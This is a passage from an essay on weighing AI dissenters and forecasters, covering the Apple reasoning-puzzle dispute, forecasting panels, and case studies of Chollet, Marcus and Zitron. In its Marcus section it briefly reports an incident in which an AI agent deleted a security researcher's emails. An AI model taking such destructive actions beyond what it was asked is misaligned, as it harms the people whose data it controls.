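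Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that this benefit is fragile. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent. When Rosenstock and colleagues widened that gap, enlarged the group or gave each researcher more data per round, the benefit disappeared and restricting communication only wasted time. They also note that stubborn researchers have the same effect in the model as poor communication, because they keep testing. But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps researchers divided can also delay agreement on a good theory.

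If the model is reasonably accurate, stubborn minorities matter less in disputes over what an existing AI system can do, since people can test it easily and often. They matter more in choosing research directions, where feedback is slow and noisy, as it was for neural networks. But D helps her field only because she started out more confident than the others, so her usefulness to the field gives outsiders no extra reason to believe her.

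### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth with Brown and Rogers, tested whether an appointed devil's advocate can replace a real dissenter. It compared small groups discussing a problem, each with one member who opposed the rest. In some groups, the others believed the dissenter was sincere. In the rest, they knew the person had been told to play devil's advocate, and they either knew that the person agreed with the assigned position, knew that the person held the opposite view, or knew nothing about the person's real opinion.

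In an experiment by Nemeth and colleagues, a sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the devil's advocates, including one who believed the assigned position. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

These were short discussions in small groups, and they show only that sincere dissent makes other people think harder, which it can do even when the dissenter is wrong. The results do not show that devil's advocates are useless, since a group with nobody arguing the other side may do even worse. But the results are a reason not to ignore the dissenter altogether, because listeners got more out of an argument when they thought the speaker meant it. A motivated contrarian who seems sincere could have the same good effect.

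### How to check an anomaly

Someone who wants to judge an anomaly in AI on its merits can ask five questions:

1. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong?
2. Do other people get the same result?
3. Does it survive the obvious explanations, such as test questions in the training data, poor prompting or flawed scoring?
4. Do newer models show it too?
5. Does the dissenter's theory predict further cases?

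A good example is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They tested *reasoning models*, chatbots that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy puzzles and much better on harder ones, but both failed completely past a certain difficulty. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

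The result is more specific than "AI cannot reason" because the researchers named the models, the puzzles and the puzzle sizes at which each model failed. Similarly, the research group METR reported in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks with AI tools, which is much easier to check than "AI makes programmers slower."

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles a few weeks later and reproduced only part of the original findings. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to work through it a few moves at a time. But the failures on the River Crossing puzzle mostly disappeared.

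Those failures came from flawed scoring. The puzzle asks the player to ferry pairs of people across a river under certain rules. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, it has no solution, yet the models scored zero for failing to find one. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, models handled more than 100 pairs. But flawed scoring can't explain every failure in the original study, because some models failed with three pairs, which can be solved in eleven moves.

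In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude, Alex Lawsen also blamed the instructions. He argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because they were told to list every move and didn't have room. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, which need about 10,000 *tokens* (fragments of words) at roughly ten per move, and the models had up to 64,000. Lack of room would therefore explain failures from about 13 disks, which need some 82,000 tokens, but not the failures at ten. Lawsen later said he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained errors, though many people had shared it as a serious refutation. He made a better point by asking models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they wrote one that worked.

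So the models had the right method but could not carry it out move by move for long without an error. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time. Its chance of solving seven disks, which takes 127 moves, is 0.995¹²⁷, or about 53 percent. For ten disks it is 0.995¹⁰²³, or about 0.6 percent. A small error rate per move can therefore look like a sudden collapse in reasoning.

Leaked test questions are more often a problem when a system succeeds than when it fails, because having seen the answers raises the score. The Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks, so familiarity may have helped the models with it. The Apple researchers suggested that the models did worse on River Crossing because larger versions are rare online.

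The models in the study are now nearly two years old, so anyone who cites it as evidence about current systems should repeat it on a current model. How people use a model can matter as much as its age. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves and had copies of a small model vote on each one. The copies completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

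A reader needs to compare the theory's predictions about further cases with those of a rival. If models only imitate familiar patterns and collapse when problems become complex, they should also fail at other long tasks, even with tools. If they reason adequately but make occasional slips, they should do much better when they can write programs and check their work. AI agents that can do these things finish a day's worth of software engineering, which favours the second theory, though programming is also an unusually familiar subject for them. Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" found a real weakness, but a much narrower one than its title suggests.

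Some commentators dismissed Apple's study because the company lagged behind its rivals in AI. That was a reason to check the study, but readers could not have inferred from Apple's position that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible.

### When nobody can check everything

The main objection to judging only arguments is that there are too many to check. Anyone can post a striking example of an AI failure in minutes, but checking it may take days. A critic who raises objections faster than others can answer them will seem to be winning, and Biddle and Leuschner think bad dissent wears scientists down in this way.

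Signs can reduce the work of checking claims. Suppose it takes ten hours to check a claim properly. Checking all 1,000 dissenting claims in the earlier example would take 10,000 hours and find the 50 correct ones, or 200 hours per correct claim. Checking only the 220 that come with the first sign would take 2,200 hours and find 30 correct claims, or about 73 hours per correct claim. An observer with limited time should therefore use the dissenter's conduct to decide which claims to check, and once a claim has been checked, use the result to decide whether to believe it. That observer would never check the other 20 correct claims, which matters less if other observers use different signs.

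A lay reader can also rely on other people's checks. After a few weeks, even people who could not prove that the larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution could learn that this was so. The reader should look for someone who repeated the test, preferably someone who had hoped for a different result, and see whether the dissenter acknowledged what they found. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, reject responsiveness to criticism as a general test of which dissent deserves a hearing. Still, a reader who has already seen a good answer to a claim can reasonably move on when someone repeats it without new evidence.

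Claims about what a chatbot can do are unusually easy to check, because a reader can often type in the question. The same system may fail once and succeed the next nine times, so one attempt proves little, but ten attempts take only a few minutes.

When readers cannot test a claim, Miller suggests asking what best explains the consensus. Agreement probably reflects knowledge if the experts mean the same things by their terms, draw on several independent kinds of evidence, and differ in background, employer and politics. The consensus that HIV causes AIDS easily meets these conditions. Muehlhauser's search for experts suggested that there may be no informed consensus to test on the long-term danger of AI.

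## Did good forecasting habits help people foresee AI progress?

Superforecasters show most of the signs of reliable judgment. They have excellent records, revise often, and publish probabilities that anyone can check. But they earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date, and what makes people good at those questions may not help with AI. Since 2022, superforecasters, experts and ordinary people have made many dated forecasts about AI, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare the three groups.

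### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade one another. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute graded the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

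Four of the answers were results of AI systems on tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
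| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected less progress than there was, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the skilled forecasters did. Someone who chose AI advisers in 2022 by their forecasting records would have chosen the less accurate group.

Across all 38 questions, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored far worse, at about the level of the bottom 3 percent of participants.

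Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Superforecasters had expected less change than experts in both fields, so they were closer on climate technology and further off on AI. A general expectation of slow change would produce both results without any insight into either subject.

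Predicting no change, or that the current trend would continue, did at least as well as individual forecasters. The institute thinks these two simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

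As mentioned earlier, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about catastrophes before 2100.

### The panel that followed

The tournament ended shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasters had some excuse for being surprised, more than participants in the institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP began in June 2025 and regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *Introducing LEAP*, superforecasters and experts gave similar answers to most questions in the first three rounds, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of comparisons and more in 21 percent. The heads of AI companies expected far more than the typical expert. Amodei, for example, had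 said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything.

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He joined the panel that August. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

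| Forecast | Other panelists | Todd | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, at the end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of expert work, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
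| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the rate they reach by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion (leading companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's fifth forecast was on the share of work people do with the help of AI. Most panelists expected 4 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Three of the five results fell within Todd's ranges, and the other two were far above them. He thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too optimistic.

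The programming forecasts look especially bad, but the test is small. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected AI to score 14 percent on the test's hardest problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of these problems. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had together solved three.

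In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The AI Forecast Ledger marked predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman as wrong, but this is consistent with Todd's ranking because the Ledger checks whether something happened by the stated date, while Todd looks at how far off the date was. His method is more lenient toward the leaders, and it is hard to apply to forecasts as vague as Amodei's on code. The AI 2027 scenario also overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) first put measured progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's predicted pace, and later at about 75 percent.

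Almost everyone underestimated AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

### Mathematics

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

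A median date does not fully show how wrong someone was, because a person who said 2054 might still have given a 10 percent chance to 2026. But other groups also expected a long wait. The median expert on the panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter said at least 81 percent, and the least optimistic quarter said 30 percent or less. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people who answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035, though that question required the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. Todd had given a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. He had thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers long before it produced new ideas.

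In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the advance. Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about this, but one success does not show that Schmidt has unusual foresight, since many technology executives make bold predictions.

### A question that measured something else

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported the average answer for that scenario, 23 percent, as the probability experts gave to rapid progress by 2030.

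The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely. If it happens, the panelist expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, expects 20 percent to choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36 percent

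even though the panelist's own probability is 23. Nobody can work backwards from the share to the probability without knowing how much each panelist trusts the others. At least one superforecaster admitted having misread the question, and others probably did too.

The institute corrected its wording. Its researchers defended the format, saying they can score a prediction of what the panel will say, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. They also said their main findings did not depend on this question, and titotal agreed the rest of the report remained valid.

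The commenter who first noticed the problem with the survey was right about it, but also strongly doubted AI progress and put the chance of AI reaching even the "slow" scenario by 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. So far, that forecast looks badly wrong. The slow scenario includes household robots, which may still disappoint, but it also describes AI as rarely solving difficult new problems, and AI had already gone beyond that by 2026.

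### How each group revised its views

In its first round, the panel rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in April and May 2026, as described in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

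| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, and the public hardly revised theirs. After these revisions, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts on some questions. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. They expected AGI, strictly defined, in 2047, and experts expected it in 2050.

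Superforecasters and experts still underestimated the pace of AI progress. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would be able to complete tasks 3.5 hours long by the end of 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

A panel of superforecasters, experts and members of the public also predicted when AI would beat the accuracy superforecasters achieved in 2024 on ForecastBench. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, stressed in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that many of them thought an early AI win would mean little, because many of the questions were about weather, sport and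 financial data, where access to data matters more than judgment. By July 2026 AI had probably drawn level, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An AI system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which depend more on judgment. So the superforecasters came closest on the date, though all three groups were late. The main reason some of them gave for discounting an AI win now looks weaker.

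The gap has nearly closed in other tests too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points.

Some forecasters openly admitted they had been wrong. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote, "I think they are close now." He had based his old view on a doubt that language models could produce new insights, and he dropped that doubt when they began solving open problems in mathematics. He disclosed that he works with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gives him an interest in the new view, but the scores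 support it. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

### Why careful people were too slow

Reliance on base rates is one likely cause. The Good Judgment Project taught its volunteers to start from them, and most of its questions ended with the status quo intact. Some panelists who thought AI unlikely to solve a Millennium problem also used a base rate, noting that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within 15 years would be about 45 percent. But that is the rate at which people solved these problems, and the question was about AI.

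In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters also expected the inputs to AI progress to grow slowly. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, they expected AI spending to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91 percent. They expected training methods to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 1.6 to 4.5 times. Spending and efficiency multiplied together would grow about fivefold in three years at the superforecasters' highest figures and about tenfold at Epoch AI's lowest.

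Todd blames his own errors on a related habit. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also added points where he should have multiplied. If a score goes from 2 to 4 to 8 percent in successive half-years, adding four points each half-year gives 16 percent a year later, while doubling gives 32. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

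Base rates are still a reasonable place to start, since extrapolating the current trend did as well as anyone in the tournament. But it is hard to choose what to extrapolate, and a good record in geopolitics probably helps little with that.

Perhaps superforecasters knew too little about AI. The experts' higher probabilities in the tournament support this, and so does a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. At about the start of 2025, the survey's organisers asked 421 people to forecast that year. They recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and most worked in or studied the field, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

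| Question about the end of 2025 | Figure they were given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity puzzles (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
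| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast 32 percent months later, for a date a year further off. But the group missed revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Members who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so expecting them soon does not explain the good forecasts.

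Other evidence suggests that expertise alone was not enough. The AI researchers who said 2054 had published at the field's top conferences. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in forecasting contests the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, forecasters underestimated progress on hard tests and experts underestimated it even more. On the panel, 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance. Following the test results closely may have helped more than a career in the field, though one-year forecasts are easier than three-year ones.

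The comparison may also be less informative than it looks, because rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four AI results in the 2022 tournament. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1. If one result made the others nearly certain, the ratio would be closer to that of a single result, roughly 2 to 4.

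Forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2021 and 2022, and again in 2025. Rational forecasters cannot predict whether their next revision will be up or down, yet by 2025 anyone who knew this history could have guessed that the next one would be up. But all these forecasts come from one period of fast progress, and if progress slows, the cautious forecasters will look better.

The evidence so far suggests that good forecasting habits went with sincerity and general skill, but did not distinguish the people who were right about AI. Superforecasters were far more accurate than the public, and they revised their forecasts more than the experts did when the evidence changed. But the forecasts closest to the actual pace of AI progress came from company leaders, who had the most to gain from saying that progress would be fast, and from a group of mostly junior enthusiasts.

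It was reasonable to discount the leaders' word, since the leaders might have predicted fast progress in any year, but it would have been a mistake to treat their vested interest as a reason to expect slow progress. The test scores were public, and by the end of 2025 they provided enough evidence to correct Todd's forecasts.

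## Case histories from disputes over what AI can do

Forecasting panels show which habits go with accuracy on average, but people usually have to judge one dissenter at a time. These six cases concern individuals and small teams who thought AI could do more, or less, than was commonly believed. Each raises the same five questions. Did the dissenters make claims that could prove false? Did they look for evidence against their own views? Did they revise those views when events went against them? Did their reasons hold up, as well as their conclusions? And what has happened so far?

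The answers to the first three questions help only if a reader could have found them before anyone knew the outcome. Someone who knows how a dispute ended can always find warning signs in the loser's old articles.

### Neural networks before 2012

In the late 1990s many AI researchers preferred the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and others had developed at Bell Labs. It had mathematical guarantees that neural networks lacked. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Jürgen Schmidhuber and a few others kept working on neural networks.

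The dispute over neural networks produced predictions that could be proved wrong. In March 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs department where LeCun and Vapnik worked, made two bets with Vapnik, each for a dinner. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand mathematically why large neural networks worked. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use networks like those of 1995. LeCun signed as a witness. Jackel lost the first bet because the theory had not arrived by 2000, and Vapnik lost the second because people were still using such networks in 2005.

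The holdouts also published comparisons of their networks with rival methods. In 1998 LeCun, Bengio and two colleagues tested many methods on 10,000 handwritten digits not used in training. Their best network misread 0.7 percent of them and the best support vector machine 0.8 percent. They released the digits so that others could try to beat them. In 2002 two advocates of support vector machines did, with 0.56 percent, and a year later researchers at Microsoft got a network down to 0.4 percent. A careful reader in 2002 would have found honest, testable work on networks, and results that slightly favoured support vector machines.

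The evidence was clearer by 2011, when a network from Schmidhuber's laboratory won a contest to recognise German traffic signs in photographs, making about half as many errors as human volunteers. Someone who followed such contests could have seen the change coming a year before the rest of the field did.

The holdouts' reasons were only partly right. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time, starting without labelled examples, and many people thought this was the key to making such networks work. The network that won in 2012 was trained without this method. Hinton later said earlier networks had disappointed mainly because the datasets were far too small and the computers far too slow.

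Sincerity and persistence would not have been enough to distinguish the neural network researchers from Douglas Lenat, who also went against much of his field and explained why. In 1984 he began Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand as logical rules, and he worked on it until shortly before his death in 2023. Cyc contributed little to today's leading systems. The most visible difference before the outcome was known was that the neural network researchers kept entering the same public tests as their rivals, which Lenat's team seldom did.

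### METR and the programmers who slowed down

METR's 2025 trial produced a result that almost nobody expected, including the people who found it. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but it had increased their time by 19 percent. Economists and machine learning specialists whom METR consulted had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

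METR had no obvious reason to want its trial to show that AI slowed programmers down, since its best-known work charts how quickly AI systems are taking on longer tasks. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, told Reuters he had written down his expectation in advance: "a 2x speed up, somewhat obviously". The team examined about twenty possible explanations and gave a margin of error from a 2 percent slowdown to a 39 percent slowdown. They also warned readers not to conclude that AI slowed most programmers, or that later tools would have the same effect.

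The warning was justified. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought even these figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. So METR publicised a flaw that had biased its new result toward its famous old one.

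The gap between how long programmers thought tasks took and how long they actually took may matter for longer than the slowdown itself. With AI, tasks took METR's volunteers 1.19 times as long, but they thought the tasks had taken 0.80 times as long, so they overrated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast. If they overestimated by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7, but nobody knows whether they did.

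METR's researchers reported an anomaly without building a general theory of AI on it. Others were less careful about how long such a result stays informative. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) criticises Ed Zitron for arguing from studies of 2024 and 2025 systems when much stronger systems were available.

### François Chollet and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that most AI tests measured the wrong thing. A developer can get a high score on a fixed task by using enough training examples, so he proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns something new. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to another grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and the much more capable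 GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024.

In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that large language models were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and that OpenAI had set the field back by five to ten years. The same month, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than $1 million in prizes for programs that could solve his ARC puzzles. Few dissenters offer money for evidence against their own views. Within days Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had reached about 50 percent on a public set of the puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each one and keeping those that fitted the examples.

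That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent within the contest's cost limit and 88 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet announced the result himself, called it a surprising and important advance, and wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI. He also predicted that o3 would score below 30 percent on the next version of the test. When that version came out in March 2025, o3 scored about 3 percent. Later that year he said he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five.

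In February 2026, less than a year after the second version of Chollet's ARC-AGI test came out, a Google model passed 80 percent on it. Chollet's foundation brought out a third version, in which the solver has to discover the rules of small video games. He had already said in December 2024 that he would stop once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI, at which point AGI would have arrived. He set that condition publicly and in advance, which counts against the charge that he was moving the goalposts. But the condition also favors doubters, because a single remaining weakness is enough to justify continued doubt and there is no deadline.

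Chollet had made a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim, that training ever larger models on more text would not solve his puzzles, has held up. GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI had trained this way when it came out in early 2025, scored only about 10 percent on the first version of the puzzles. The broad claim, that language models lead away from AGI, looks much weaker, because o3 and its successors are language models with further training in working through problems at length. Since the same careful person made both claims, a reader in mid-2024 could not have judged from Chollet's conduct which was stronger, and would have needed an argument about what further training could add.

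### Gary Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus was criticising large neural networks years before chatbots became popular. In 2018 he listed ten weaknesses, including that the networks fail on cases unlike their training examples and that engineers can't build reliable products on them. In December 2022, about three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, he predicted that it would still make shocking mistakes and invent facts, and that it would not be AGI. He was right on all three counts. Accidents of the kind he worries about still occur. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) cites incidents including one in which an AI agent deleted a Meta security researcher's emails.

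Marcus underestimated how far unreliable systems could go. "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Most of the essay is about errors and reasoning, but readers naturally took the title as a forecast that progress would stall, and progress continued. He was also too quick to dismiss Eric Schmidt's prediction about mathematics. But some of his forecasts with deadlines have held up well. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, modest profits, no reliable fix for invented facts and no massive advance. Most of this came true. The clearest exception was o3, which OpenAI announced eleven days before the deadline.

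He has been unusually willing to name tests. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. With the computer scientist Ernest Davis he proposed five tasks:

- follow the story of a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

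Marcus would lose if AI managed at least three. Musk did not take the bet.

At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Gary Marcus on ten tasks, with a panel of judges. The tasks include Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries as well as code and proofs. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than 20/22, or about 91 percent, sure of winning.

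Neither deadline has passed. AI's progress in mathematics has brought the proof task within reach, but cooking in a stranger's kitchen looks much further off. The code task may cause an argument, because professional programmers also seldom write 10,000 lines without a bug. If the judges read "bug-free" literally, Marcus could win that point against a system that outperforms most professional programmers.

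Marcus has argued since at least 2001 that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit rules and programs. When chatbots began to write and run code, he wrote that o3 and a rival model from Musk's company had vindicated this view. The view predates those models, so it was not an excuse made up afterwards. But it lets him count both a chatbot's failures without code tools and its successes with them as support. To make the view testable, he would have to name a failure with those tools, or a success without them, that would count against it.

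### Ed Zitron's dated and undated claims

Ed Zitron writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about the technology industry, and journalists often ask him for the case that AI is a financial bubble. In 2026 Dan Luu, who had earlier graded futurists' predictions, graded Zitron's in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu says that he owns ordinary index funds, does not work at an AI company and has never held a strong view for or against AI progress.

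Luu began with a list of failed predictions that someone had posted on Reddit to mock Zitron, but worried that the poster had picked the worst. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the original posts. He then dropped predictions that were almost certain to come true, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit poster had marked that prediction wrong because OpenAI survived, but Luu points out that OpenAI did raise the money. Leaving out safe predictions lowers Zitron's success rate, but Luu responds that people don't cite Zitron for those.

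The predictions that remained did badly:

- In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in 2025, Google's 15 percent and Microsoft's 17 percent, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026.
- He called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline.
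- He thought that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion. It sold for $60 billion, as Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, notes in quoting Luu's list.
- Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he said no later than the second quarter of 2026.

A reader could have doubted Zitron's claim about Meta at the time. His evidence was a fall in Facebook's users reported by an outside tracking firm, while Meta's own accounts showed rising usage, revenue and profit.

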